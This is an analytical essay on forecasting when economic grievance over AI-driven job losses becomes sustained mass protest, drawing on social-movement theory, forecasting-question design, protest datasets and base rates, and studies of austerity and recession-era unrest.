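# Forecasting when economic grievance over AI becomes sustained mass mobilization

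## Two explanations of why people mobilize

Mass mobilization is collective action, such as demonstrations, strikes, occupations and blockades, by large numbers of people who want a government, employer or other authority to change course. It counts as sustained when it stays above a stated size and continues or recurs for a stated time. Social scientists have long disagreed about its causes, and most of their explanations are of two kinds. According to grievance theories, people mobilize because they suffer or feel wronged, so unrest should follow hardship. According to organization theories, grievances are always common, and mobilization depends on resources, networks and political opportunities.

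The disagreement matters to anyone forecasting how people will respond to losing work, pay or prospects to artificial intelligence (AI). Firms close and trades shrink in every country, in good years as well as bad, but lasting mass movements are rare. Forecasters who predict a movement after every loss will usually be wrong, and those who always predict quiet will miss the cases that matter. Forecasters therefore need to identify the few places where losses will lead to a movement, and the two families of theory point to different signs.

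### From a loss to a movement

An economic loss can lead to a felt grievance, then a first protest, and then a sustained movement, but each stage can occur without leading to the next.

A clerk who loses her job to software may retire, retrain or attribute the loss to bad luck. The loss becomes a grievance when she thinks it is unjust, and the grievance has a target only once she blames someone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes forecasts in which societies yield to AI without resistance, and argues that who or what the public holds responsible for layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them. A company that cites AI for cuts it would have made anyway can therefore create a grievance over AI, while a company that quietly stops hiring may create none.

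Grievances can also fail to produce protest. In *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly observed that many groups never mobilize and that some mobilized groups never act. One reason is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. If a march wins better severance pay, the people who stayed at home get it too, so each person has a reason to leave the marching to others. People may also hide their anger until they see enough others show theirs.

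A first protest may lead nowhere, and even a large wave of protest ends. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) summarizes Sidney Tarrow's study of Italy between 1965 and 1975, when workers, students, religious reformers and left-wing party factions all protested. Some of the protest turned violent, which gave the state grounds for repression, and other activists moderated their demands and moved into conventional politics.

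A sustained movement is much less likely than any single step in the chain leading to it, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all large losses become a shared grievance, a fifth of those grievances produce a protest, and a tenth of those protests last. Then one loss in a hundred leads to a sustained movement. The chain also separates the start of a movement, or onset, from its persistence, which may have different causes. Grievance theories mainly explain how a loss turns into anger, while organization theories assume the anger exists and explain who can act on it.

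### Grievance theories

The best-known grievance theory comes from *Why Men Rebel* (1970), by the American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. Its central idea is relative deprivation. *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011) repeats his original definition: "actors' perception of discrepancy between their value expectations and their value capabilities". Gurr used "value expectations" for the possessions and living standards that people think are theirs by right, and "value capabilities" for those they think they can obtain and keep.

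Relative deprivation, in Gurr's sense, is the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they believe they can get. People in a village that has always been poor may feel little of it if they expect to stay poor, while a well-paid translator who took her career for granted and now sees it disappearing may feel a great deal. A student who has trained for a profession and comes to believe that it will not hire him is also deprived in this sense, even though he has not lost any income.

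James Davies, another American political scientist, extended the idea to timing, arguing that revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and rising satisfactions gives way to a short, sharp reversal. Expectations keep rising while what people get falls, and the gap widens quickly until people find it intolerable. Davies called this pattern the J-curve because the line showing what people get, a long rise followed by a short drop, looks like an upside-down J. For example, a worker whose pay rises by 3% a year for ten years and then falls by 10% still earns about a fifth more than when she started, but about 13% less than she had come to expect. Under Davies's theory, she is more likely to rebel than a neighbour whose pay never changed.

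Gurr's book calls the same pattern "progressive deprivation". *Why Men Rebel?* (2016), a post by the Dupuy Institute, which studies armed conflict, describes the kind of data that made the idea persuasive. In the figures it describes, which cover roughly 1948 to 1968, rich countries were stable and very poor ones less so. The countries in between were the least stable overall, staying stable while their economies grew but becoming unstable when growth stopped.

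In Gurr's model, whether deprivation leads to revolt depends on people's beliefs about whether political action is justified and useful, and on the balance between their capacity to organize and the government's capacity to repress or channel their anger. Much of the research that followed his book left out these factors and looked for a direct link from hardship to revolt.

### Organization theories

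That direct link proved hard to find. In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?*, Tilly (1973) argued that even Gurr's own data supported it less than Gurr thought. Gurr had studied about 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 political systems between 1961 and 1965. The factors that explained the strife included the illegitimacy of the regime, foreign support for dissidents, an illegal but active Communist party, and economic discrimination. The pace of industrialization and urbanization explained little. Gurr had to infer from these conditions what people felt they were due, and Tilly thought that was a large leap.

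Resource mobilization theory explains mobilization through organization, stressing members, money, skills and existing groups. Its standard statement is McCarthy and Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). They were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement's rank and file, provided someone organizes the movement and it can draw on the power and resources of an established elite. They took this assumption from two colleagues who had themselves called it extreme. If discontent is sufficient everywhere, it cannot explain why one place has a movement and another does not, so measuring it would not help a forecaster.

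McCarthy and Zald's example was Medicare, the public health insurance that the United States introduced for older people in the 1960s. Older Americans lobbied for it only after the bill was before Congress, and a group created by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, organized them. The elderly surely needed the money, but that need did not create the organization. McCarthy and Zald also described "conscience constituents," people who give money or time to a movement although they gain nothing directly from its success, such as Northern white liberals in the Southern civil rights movement.

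Political opportunity theory instead explains mobilization by openings in politics, such as elections, divided elites or a government that tolerates protest. Meyer traces the approach to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had large riots in the late 1960s and others did not. Cities whose governments were partly open to citizens and partly closed were the most likely to have riots. Open cities gave people easier ways to be heard, and the most closed ones discouraged or repressed dissent before it could erupt. Tilly generalized this into a curve on which protest is rare under full access and full repression and peaks somewhere between.

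Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the American civil rights movement followed Black Americans over some forty years. Their grievance was far older than the movement, but McAdam argued that their circumstances had changed. The Southern cotton economy collapsed, Black Americans moved north and became voters whom politicians wanted, and lynchings declined, which made organizing less dangerous. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools then contributed what McAdam called "cognitive liberation", a sense among people long excluded that action could work. Beliefs therefore matter in his explanation, but hope of success matters more than anger.

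For Tilly, a group is organized to the extent that its members share an identity and also know and deal with one another. He thought of the two as multiplied, so a group that completely lacks either one has no organization. The printers in a union local have plenty of both, while "all Brazilians" share an identity but have only weak ties. A town full of people with the same job isn't necessarily highly organized either. When Tilly and Edward Shorter sorted French strikes by district, they found the most in big cities and the fewest in one-industry districts, the reverse of what an influential theory had predicted.

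McCarthy and Zald warned that they had drawn mostly on American movements, and far more on the left than the right. Their theory seems to apply more widely than that warning implies. Somma (2023) finds it a powerful guide to Latin American movements, with some refinement for the different setting. The evidence for political opportunity theory is weaker. Meyer found few studies that tested it against rival explanations, and their results were mixed.

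The two families of explanation have also moved closer together. Gurr conceded in 2011 that research mostly supports Tilly's view that whether and how people are organized is the immediate source of political action. He also complained, with some justification, that Tilly never carefully explained how grievances shape that organizing. The remaining dispute is about how much knowing the size of a grievance helps a forecaster who already knows the state of organization and politics.

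### What each family predicts

Both families of explanation account for past revolts too easily. Relative deprivation comes from a 1949 study by Samuel Stouffer and colleagues of puzzling patterns of satisfaction in the army. In *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, Walker and Smith attribute its wide and loose use since then to its seductive appeal as an explanation after the fact. Meyer repeats a similar warning about political opportunity, which risks becoming "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". In 1973, while criticizing a rival theory of revolution, Tilly proposed a tougher standard. He asked how someone in France in 1788, or in Sicily in 1847, months before Palermo rose, would estimate the chance of revolution in the next few years. The predictions below are meant to help with that kind of estimate.

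| | Grievance theories | Organization theories |
|---|---|---|
| Who protests | People whose situation has fallen furthest below what they thought they were due | Members of unions, churches, professions and other existing groups, with outside supporters who may have lost nothing |
| Where | Places with the deepest losses, above all after years of growth | Places with strong organizations and a partly open political system, even if losses are deeper elsewhere |
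| When | Soon after the loss, while the gap is widening | When an election, a split among leaders or a new ally raises the chance of success, which may be long after the loss |

The two explanations disagree most about recessions. If grievances drive protest, a recession should bring more of it. McCarthy and Zald proposed that movement activity grows with the money and time people have to spare, since most households pay for food and rent before they give to a cause. They pointed to American consumer groups that were struggling to raise funds in the mid-1970s as prosperity faded. Their hypothesis is less clear about the unemployed, who have less money but more time. They also made an exception for times of crisis, without saying how severe a crisis must be. Large job losses from AI could fall under that exception.

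Grievance theories and organization theories make different predictions about two hypothetical towns, Easton and Weston. In each town, an insurer employs 3,000 people to process claims, then hands the work to AI systems and dismisses 2,000 of them, in the same month and on the same terms. The Easton clerks have a union with a hall, a strike fund and a list of phone numbers, and the local seat in parliament faces a close election in the spring. The Weston clerks worked from home and never formed a union, and their local seat is safe. If the clerks in both towns had expected the same future, their relative deprivation is equal, so grievance theories predict equal unrest. Organization theories predict a movement in Easton and little mobilization in Weston.

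Suppose that only Easton marches. That counts against a pure grievance theory, but Easton has both the union and the election, so nobody can tell which of them led to the march. The union may also have enlarged the grievance, by promising its members for years that their jobs were safe or by blaming the insurer. And the election could have discouraged marching, because clerks with a friendly candidate may prefer to canvass, as Tilly's curve allows.

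The comparison would be a better test if pay in Weston had risen for ten years before the dismissals while pay in Easton stood still. Mobilization would then be more likely in Weston according to the J-curve, but the union and the election would still make it more likely in Easton.

### Scoring a forecast

Four measures show how well a theory or model forecasts. The base rate is how often the event has happened in comparable places and periods. Recall is the share of actual events that the model predicted. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of an event that came true. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the event above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

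Suppose five of 100 comparable towns see a sustained movement in a given year, a base rate of 5%. A model predicts movements in ten towns, including four of the five that have one. Its recall is 80% (four of five) and its precision is 40% (four of ten). The AUC is based on comparing each of the five towns that had a movement with each of the 95 that did not, which makes 475 pairs. If the model gave the higher risk to the town with the movement in 418 of those pairs, its AUC is 0.88.

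Accuracy alone can hide a failure to predict movements. If five of 100 towns had movements, a forecaster who predicted quiet everywhere would be right about 95 towns but have a recall of zero. Now suppose 50 of the towns had heavy job losses, including all five with movements. A rule that predicts a movement wherever losses are heavy would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, because 45 of its 50 warnings would be false alarms. To do better, a forecaster needs a sign that distinguishes the five towns from the other 45, which could be a deeper or more sudden loss, a union, or a close election.

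## Define the event and find its base rate

In May 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether the Global Protest Tracker, a public list of major protests run by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would report a protest of 10,000 or more people in the United States before 1 July. In *Will the Global Protest Tracker report any protests in the United States* (2025), 71 forecasters put the chance at 75%. The first "No Kings" protests against President Trump took place across the country in June and were among the largest single-day demonstrations in American history, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Crowd Counting Consortium*. The question still resolved No because it depended on what one tracker showed by a certain date, so someone who correctly predicted the protests could still have lost points.

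A forecasting question must specify the country, the deadline, the minimum size and duration, which forms of action count, how to decide whether a protest is about AI, and which source will be used to settle it. Otherwise, two people could settle it differently. Each of these choices also changes the probability, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

### Country and deadline

A crowd of 100,000 is about one in 3,400 Americans but one in 60 Danes. *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, set a threshold of 500,000 people anywhere in the world. Its creator then added that a smaller demonstration would count if it "appears to be massive" for the country's population. Traders cannot know in advance what will look massive to the creator. A fixed share of the population, such as 0.1%, would adjust for country size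 without making traders guess.

Questions about "any country" are also much more likely to resolve "yes" than they look. If 40 countries each have an independent 1% chance of a movement, the chance of at least one movement is about 33%. A longer deadline has a similar effect. An event with a 2% chance each year has nearly a 10% chance of happening within five years.

A forecast needs a release date for the data as well as a deadline for the event. Good Judgment Open's *How many workers in the US will be involved in major work* (2024) covers strikes that begin in 2025. The forecasting site settles the question using the first figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, which the site expected in February 2026. Specifying the first release prevents a dispute if the agency later revises its numbers.

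### Size, duration and form

Setting a minimum size can exclude most events while still counting most of the people involved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only stoppages of 1,000 or more workers, and for 2023 it reported 33 of them, involving 458,900 workers. Good Judgment Open's *How many workers in the US will be involved in any work* (2024) relies on the Labor Action Tracker, which has no minimum and lists 470 stoppages involving 539,000 workers for the same year. The Bureau's count has 93% fewer stoppages but only 15% fewer workers, though differences in method may explain some of the gap.

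Crowds are harder to count than strikers. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, which monitors political violence and protest worldwide) explains that organizers may inflate a turnout and opponents may play it down. Traders on Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* asked whether the low, middle or high estimate would count, and whether crowds in several cities could be added together. They had put the chance at 74% without knowing how the crowd would be counted. The 500,000-person question stood at 71%, only three points lower, although it requires five times the crowd by an earlier date. Thin trading or the exception for "massive" crowds may explain the small gap, and the two figures may come from different days.

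The duration requirement is the part of the definition most likely to exclude a real movement by accident. American organizers often rely on national days of action, which ACLED describes as producing "large single-day spikes in protest activity alongside weeks of relative calm". The second No Kings day, 18 October 2025, drew an estimated 7 million people in about 2,600 places, according to International IDEA's *United States of America* (2025). The third came on 28 March 2026. A rule requiring consecutive days would miss these protests and could also miss the French yellow vests, who marched mainly on Saturdays. Counting active weeks within a longer window would capture weekly marches but still miss No Kings, whose three days were months apart.

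The form of action matters because people can respond to the same grievance in different ways. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all four incumbent city council members after the council approved a data center. That was a serious political defeat, but it would not count toward a forecast of street protest. A strike can also involve more people than any march without anyone protesting in the street. *Raleigh Report* (Raleigh, 2026) found that riots made up only 11.3% of more than a million protests and riots over about six years. Excluding riots from a question about duration is still risky, because a movement whose marches turned violent in the second week would be recorded as over while it was still going on.

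### When a protest is about AI

By early May 2026, ACLED had counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centers in the United States that year, more than 40% of them in April. CoStar News (2026) reported that thousands of people protested in at least 142 American locations on 18 July. Companies build many of these centers for AI, so a loosely worded question about "AI protests" could count all of these demonstrations. But the local complaints ACLED describes are about power, water and land. A resident who protests over her electricity bill has an economic grievance, but it is not about losing work to AI.

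The opposite mistake is also possible, since workers replaced by software may march against their employer and never mention AI. Jedlička's argument that public blame matters more than the true cause of a layoff suggests classifying a protest by what its organizers demand. This rule is practical because judges can read the demands in a leaflet but can rarely establish why a company cut its staff.

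Most large protests have several demands. Raw Story's *Explosion of protests in Trump 2.0 prove experts were dead wrong* reports that Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who co-founded the Crowd Counting Consortium, named the presidency, democracy and immigration as the top three claims in the American protests of Trump's second term. To handle mixed demands, a question writer can count any protest that mentions AI, only those where AI is one of the main reasons, or only those where it is the main purpose.

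Counting every protest where AI is mentioned would include too many that are mainly about something else. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0*, coders copy slogans from signs, banners and chants into a field for claims, and software then searches that field for keywords to assign issue labels to the event. If "AI" were one of the keywords, the software could label a march about rents as an AI protest because of a single placard.

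Metaculus' *How many major US labor strikes with generative AI* uses the middle test. It covers strikes in 2029 that have generative AI as "one of their main reasons", and eleven forecasters expected about five such strikes. Manifold's *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* uses the strict test. It required 10,000 people and opposition to AI as the "primary purpose", and it resolved No. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike sought limits on AI as well as better pay, so it would probably pass the middle test but fail the strict one. Traders on Manifold asked whether it would count.

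The strict test suits a forecast about AI and work best because it excludes general anti-government protests in which AI is just one more complaint. But it could also exclude a broad movement against unemployment, which might be the most likely form for anger over AI to take. A forecaster who worries about that can write a second question with the looser test and compare the two probabilities.

### An example question

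The following question combines these choices.

**Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will demonstrations in the United States over the loss of work, pay or career prospects to AI draw at least 100,000 people a week in at least four weeks of some eight-week period?** Weeks run from Monday to Sunday, and the four weeks must fall entirely within these dates. A week's total is the sum of the Crowd Counting Consortium's low size estimates for all qualifying events. An event without an estimate adds nothing, and an event that lasts several days adds only its largest day in that week. Marches, rallies, occupations and blockades count, even if some participants turn violent. Votes, petitions, online events, strikes and picket lines do not count, but a march or rally by strikers does. An event qualifies if its organizers' main stated purpose, rather than one of several equal demands, is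 to prevent, reverse or win compensation for the loss of jobs, pay or career prospects to AI. Protests against data centers must meet the same test. Three judges, whom the question's author names before it opens, decide doubtful cases by majority, using data available on 31 March 2029. If the Consortium has stopped publishing, they use the lowest crowd estimates reported by the Associated Press or Reuters.

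The rule of four weeks in eight allows for weekly marches and for pauses. The clause about the largest day is needed because the Consortium's coders record each day of a continuing event separately. Without that clause, 15,000 people who occupied a square for a week would count as 105,000.

### Data that could settle it

*Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024) lists nine protest data sets, most of which rely on international news. The most likely sources for a question about mass mobilization are four of these and the Crowd Counting Consortium. The largest is GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), which uses software to extract events from news reports.

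| Data set | Coverage | What it includes | Crowd size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | World, from 1979, more complete from 2015 | Demonstrations, strikes, riots and other protests | None | Software misreads articles, and more news coverage can look like more protest |
| ACLED | World, with Africa from 1997 and some regions only since about 2020 | Demonstrations and riots by three or more people | Five bands, the top one 10,000 or more | No variable for the reason, and a default size where reports give none |
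| Carnegie tracker | World, from 2017 | Significant anti-government protests | Number of protesters | Relies on English-language news and leaves out protests against employers |
| Mass Mobilization | 162 countries, 1990–2014 | Protests by 50 or more people | Yes | Ends too early to settle a new question |
| Crowd Counting Consortium | United States, from 2017 | Political gatherings of any size, without strikes since April 2023 | Low and high estimates | Sizes missing for many events |

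The sources disagree about how many protests there have been. Chenoweth's team at the Consortium counted more than 40,000 American protests between Trump's return to office and 31 January 2026. GZERO Media's *Who's protesting in 2026?* (2026) reports that ACLED counted just over 23,000 in a slightly longer period, to late March. The Consortium includes one-person protests and online events, while ACLED's codebook requires at least three people meeting in person. This explains some of the gap, and differences in how the two groups search for events may explain more. A forecaster who takes a base rate from one source and settles the question with the other could be wrong by nearly half because of that mismatch alone.

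Size data are weaker still. Chenoweth's team had crowd sizes for only 41% of those 40,000 protests. In July 2026 ACLED began using a language model to sort crowds into five size bands. ACLED (2026) reports that the model is 98% accurate, but the model works from ACLED's written notes and cannot correct an inflated figure in the original news story. The top band starts at 10,000, so a march of 12,000 and one of half a million get the same label. ACLED puts events with no reported size in the band for 20 to 99 people, on the grounds that journalists usually report the size of large protests. If that is right, most of the missing sizes in the Consortium's data belong to small events, and the weekly totals leave out much less than 59% of participants.

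Recorded protest dates also depend on news coverage. According to the *MM codebook*, the Mass Mobilization data may record a protest as ending on the day of the last news report about it, so a movement that reporters stop covering can look shorter than it was. Coverage also varies by subject and country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) built a separate tracker for climate protests after its staff noticed that only a fraction of the thousands held each year received much media attention. Small protests over AI could also go unnoticed.

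GDELT is the hardest to check. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* traces how its protest data was extracted for six European countries over seven years, and describes "a long string of invisible or semi-visible tasks" behind such figures. GDELT is useful for long comparisons across the world, but it can't be used to settle the example question because it has no crowd sizes. The Consortium's data can, because it is published monthly and includes both sizes and claims. Its coders begin each summary of claims with the purpose of the event, which helps the judges tell a main demand from a stray placard. Base rates drawn from its early years need some care because, according to an analysis in Waging Nonviolence (2025), collection methods changed over the project's first eight years.

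### How often protests turn into movements

Cantoni and colleagues used GDELT to study 1.2 million protests in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. They classed a run of protest as a durable movement if, for at least ten consecutive days (allowing for a one-day gap), a country had more than twice its average number of protests, in at least twice the average number of places. They counted every protest in the country during the run as part of the movement, whatever it was about.

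By this rule, 95.6% of protests were one-off events and 4.3% belonged to durable movements. The rest recurred on the same date for at least five years, like the protests on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. The chance that a new protest will grow into a movement is much lower than 4.3%, because the protests in that group formed only 6,014 movements, compared with about 1.12 million one-off events. If each movement began with one protest, about one new protest in 190 started a movement.

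Most of the movements that started were short. The median length was 15 days, and 3,706 of the 6,014 lasted 10 to 15 days. Only 188, or 3%, lasted 31 to 35 days. The longest included the 1996–97 protests against President Milošević in Serbia, at 41 days, and the 2019 protests in Chile that began over public transport fares, at 38.

In mature democracies, 48% of movements outlasted the 10-to-15-day band, compared with 33% in autocracies and weak democracies. If a movement in a mature democracy reaches its tenth day, a forecaster can therefore give it roughly even odds of continuing past the fifteenth.

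The researchers also checked whether such runs could arise by chance. They assigned the protests random dates and applied the same rule, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, they found about 42 durable movements, compared with 6,014 using the actual dates, and none of the random ones lasted more than 15 days. This is good evidence that protests cluster in time, but not that each cluster is one movement. Two unrelated campaigns in the same fortnight would be counted as one, and a burst of attention from foreign reporters could make a cluster look larger or longer.

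The rule also sets no minimum crowd size. In a country where GDELT usually records one protest a week, one small protest a day in the same square could count as a movement. The 50,392 protests across 6,014 movements average about eight per movement, over an average duration of 16 days, which suggests that many movements were thinly recorded. These averages are hard to reconcile with a rule requiring ten consecutive days with only one gap, so the researchers may have allowed repeated one-day gaps or counted overlapping runs separately.

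Cantoni and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound because many movements protest only now and then. Their rule does miss such movements, including those that march once a week. But it also includes small movements, which is just as serious a problem for a forecaster interested in mass movements.

### How the definition changes the base rate

Dividing the number of movements by 8,938 country-years (218 countries over 41 years) gives rough annual rates per country, although some of the countries did not exist for the whole period and movements cluster in particular places. Rates based on crowd size look very different. Pearson's *Mass Protests*, a map of Carnegie's data, shows protests that peaked above 100,000 people.

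| Event | Where and when | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Durable movement of any size, any cause | 218 countries, 1980–2020 | About two per country every three years |
| Durable movement lasting 31 to 35 days, any cause | 218 countries, 1980–2020 | About one per country every 48 years |
| Protest above 100,000 people, any cause | United States, Brazil, France, India, Pakistan and Spain, 2019–2023 | More than two a year in each country |
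| Protest by 10,000 people mainly against AI | Western countries, to the end of 2025 | None by the Manifold question's deadline |

A forecaster could defend a starting probability of more than 50% a year or about 2% a year for "a sustained protest movement", depending on how long the movement has to last. Large protests are common in big countries, and small movements that last two weeks are common almost everywhere. The example question requires a movement that is both large and long-lasting, and no published rate covers that combination.

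The Consortium's record since 2017 offers a rough substitute. Without the test for AI, the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd should meet the threshold of 100,000 people in each of four weeks out of eight, since they were the largest and broadest mobilization in American history at the time. The 2025 and 2026 protests against Trump might also meet it, depending on turnout between the No Kings days. The protests over Gaza in late 2023 probably would not, because the Consortium counted hundreds of thousands of participants on both sides combined, across nearly 2,300 events, and the threshold requires at least 400,000 on one side in four weeks.

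One or two such movements in ten years is a rate of 10 to 20% a year, or about 19 to 36% over the question's two years. If one in twenty of them were about losing work to AI, the base rate for the example question would be between 1 and 2%. The one in twenty is a guess and the weakest number in the calculation, because no American movement of this size has yet been about AI. A forecaster who thinks AI will displace workers much faster than earlier technologies did should raise that share, but needs evidence that such job losses lead to mass protest.

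## Judge the economic shock

A forecaster who expects AI to destroy many jobs still has to estimate how much that shock alone would raise the chance of unrest. Researchers have studied this for recessions, budget cuts and trade slumps, with differing results. Protest tends to increase after a large shock, but usually only modestly. The larger increases tend to come when a government has made a decision that people can oppose.

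### Budget cuts in Europe

The longest record concerns budget cuts. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) compares government budgets with unrest in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Its count of unrest comes from an archive that coders compiled by hand from the New York Times, and includes anti-government demonstrations, riots, general strikes against government policy, political assassinations and attempts to overthrow the government. A demonstration needs only 100 people to count, so an incident can be far smaller than a mass movement. The average country had 1.5 incidents a year, and Italy had 38 in 1947, the most in the data.

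In years when spending rose as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents. Moderate cuts did not change that average, but it was 2.7 for cuts above 3% of GDP and about four for cuts of 5% or more, roughly three times the rate when spending rose.

These averages do not prove that cuts cause unrest. A recession might both force a government to cut spending and make people angry about lost jobs. Cuts of 5% of GDP are also rare, and some probably came as governments wound down wartime spending, when much else was unsettled.

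Ponticelli and Voth therefore compared each country with itself over time, controlling for growth, population, regime type, the previous year's unrest and anything that affected all the countries in the same year. A spending cut larger by 2.5% of GDP (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people, about a fifth of the average of 0.72. Tax rises had no measurable effect.

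Ponticelli and Voth also looked for cuts that had little to do with conditions at home. Governments tend to follow their neighbours, so they predicted each country's change in spending from what other countries had done the year before, giving more weight to those with nearer capitals. They left out countries that had unrest in that earlier year, in case protest had spread across borders, and they allowed for growth in the other countries. If neighbours cut spending by 1% of GDP, a country typically cut its own by about half as much the next year. A predicted cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, about ten times the simpler estimate.

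Ponticelli and Voth suggest that politicians avoid cuts when they fear unrest. If so, governments make most of their cuts in calm periods, and a simple comparison of cuts and unrest understates the danger. That is plausible, but the gap to be explained is very large. In the most demanding version of the test, the link between neighbours' budgets and a country's own falls just short of the strength that economists usually require. Neighbours may also cut together because they share a problem, such as a currency crisis, that itself causes unrest. The study is good evidence that spending cuts lead to unrest, but a forecaster should not rely on the larger figure.

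Unrest rose in the year of the cuts, not the year after, and in two cases with daily data it clustered around the announcement. The French prime minister Alain Juppé presented his austerity plan on 15 November 1995, and most of the protests against it came in November and December. Italians protested in October and November 1994 against cuts planned for the following year. People in both countries mobilized before they felt the cuts. But Ponticelli and Voth found no sign that unrest rises in the year before a weak economy, either because people do not protest over expected hardship or because they fail to foresee it. An announced decision may therefore be a better warning sign than a gloomy economic forecast.

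The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in full democracies, and it was stronger where more people had telephones. But the less democratic group had only 267 yearly observations, compared with 904 for full democracies, and its estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

### Recessions

Ponticelli and Voth also used their results to compare spending cuts with recessions. The table shows how many incidents per year they predicted for a country of 10 million people.

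| Spending cut | Economy shrinks by 2% | Economy shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5% of GDP | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10% of GDP | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Deepening the cut from 1% to 10% of GDP in a mild recession raises the prediction from 0.11 to 0.72 incidents a year. The paper's text rounds 0.72 up to 1, but its detailed predictions reach 1 only for a cut of about 15%. With the cut kept at 1%, deepening the recession from 2% to 10% raises the prediction from 0.11 to 0.27. On these numbers, a severe recession without severe cuts adds only about one incident every six years.

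The contrast is probably too sharp. When Ponticelli and Voth separated short-run swings in the economy from its long-run trend, each percentage point of growth lost in a downturn was associated with 0.038 more incidents, over half the effect of cutting spending by 1% of GDP. When they repeated the analysis outside Europe with GDELT data for 1979 to 2014, a point of lost growth was associated with about as many additional protests as a spending cut of that size. Recessions seem to raise the risk of unrest, though by an uncertain amount.

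Their result for unemployment is more directly relevant to AI. For the years after 1970, they could also include changes in the unemployment rate, and they found no detectable link with unrest after controlling for spending and growth. Job losses may still contribute to unrest, because unemployment rises mostly in recessions and the growth figures may already reflect some of its effect. But the result doesn't support forecasting that unrest will rise in step with the unemployment rate.

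Cantoni and colleagues, who studied a much larger, worldwide set of protests, similarly concluded that a bad economy may contribute to protest without being enough to set it off. Countries had somewhat more protest in years when youth unemployment or inequality was high or incomes were low. All of these links were weak, and they were weaker still in autocracies and weak democracies. Economic growth predicted protest less well than income level did.

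### Protest after the 2008 crisis

The 2008 financial crisis was a much larger shock than an ordinary recession. Between 2007 and 2013, unemployment in the European Union rose from 17 million to 26 million people. If hardship were enough to cause mass protest, most of the continent should have seen it.

*Contention in times of crisis* (Kriesi, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2020) used reports from English-language news agencies to trace protest in 30 European countries from 2000 to 2015. It found intense protest in some countries and periods but no single European wave. Protesters mostly used familiar forms, such as strikes and demonstrations, and were largely peaceful even in the countries with the most protest. Many Latvians responded to the crisis by leaving the country.

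The order of events in Europe fits the evidence on budget cuts. Governments at first increased spending to soften the crisis, and welfare states protected many people from the worst of it, especially in the north-west. Governments turned to austerity when the euro crisis began in 2010. According to Kriesi and colleagues, intense and sustained protest came when hardship led people to expect help from their national government and they did not get it.

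*Economic Grievances, Political Grievances, and Protest* (Kriesi and Wang, 2020), a chapter of the same book, found that economic protest was strongest when economic conditions and satisfaction with the political system worsened at the same time. The pattern was clearest in southern Europe, where the crisis was severe and countries were also falling behind the rest of the continent. People there could see that other countries were doing better, which may have made it easier to blame their own leaders.

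The book pays little attention to how well organized people were in each country. This matters for comparing theories because differences in organization could explain part of what the book attributes to grievances. Kriesi and colleagues assumed that developed democracies always have enough organizations to take up a grievance if it is pressing enough, so they did not look closely at organization. McCarthy and Zald had assumed nearly the opposite, that there is always enough discontent for a movement.

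The effect of a sudden shock may also fade quickly. Democratic Audit's *Fierce but short-lived* (2015) reports that, in ordinary times, politically active Europeans tended to have both resources and complaints. Just after the economic crisis, protest increased in countries such as Spain, Italy, Greece and Portugal, but it took an exceptionally steep rise in unemployment, unprecedented in some countries, and the increase in participation did not last. A forecaster could reasonably expect such a shock to help start a movement more than it helps sustain one.

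The Occupy movement offers evidence from outside Europe. It began in 2011 with a camp near Wall Street protesting inequality and the influence of wealth on politics. *The Great Recession, Inequality and Occupy Protests around the World* (Yagci, 2016) uses an activist directory to count 395 Occupy protests across 180 countries other than the United States, which had another 1,033. After adjusting for the countries' population, wealth, inequality and political freedom, it finds that each percentage point of growth a country lost between 2007 and 2011 was associated with 2 to 4% more protests. A loss of ten points would correspond to roughly 20 to 50% more.

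More unequal countries also had more protests, and so did freer ones. Occupy protests took place in 68% of democracies but only 27% of other countries. Evidence for the J-curve was weaker, as the size of the slowdown after the boom years was statistically significant in only two of the six models in which Yagci tested it.

These counts include protests of very different sizes. The only Turkish entry was students occupying a Starbucks on a university campus over food prices. In Nigeria, where police killed several people, Occupy protests grew into a wave of strikes and civil resistance only after the government removed fuel subsidies, which raised the cost of living.

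Occupy also started about three years after the crash. Yagci argues that the link between hardship and protest depended on North American activists, who first supplied a slogan, "We are the 99 percent", and a tactic that people elsewhere could copy. Someone forecasting from the economic data of 2008 might have been right about which countries would have more protest but badly wrong about when it would start.

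### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Ponticelli and Voth's archive leaves out small protests, while GDELT includes events of any size. Cantoni and colleagues also divided the number of protests by the number of other events in the news. If a recession increases both protests and reports of government meetings, strikes abroad or bank rescues, their measure may hardly change.

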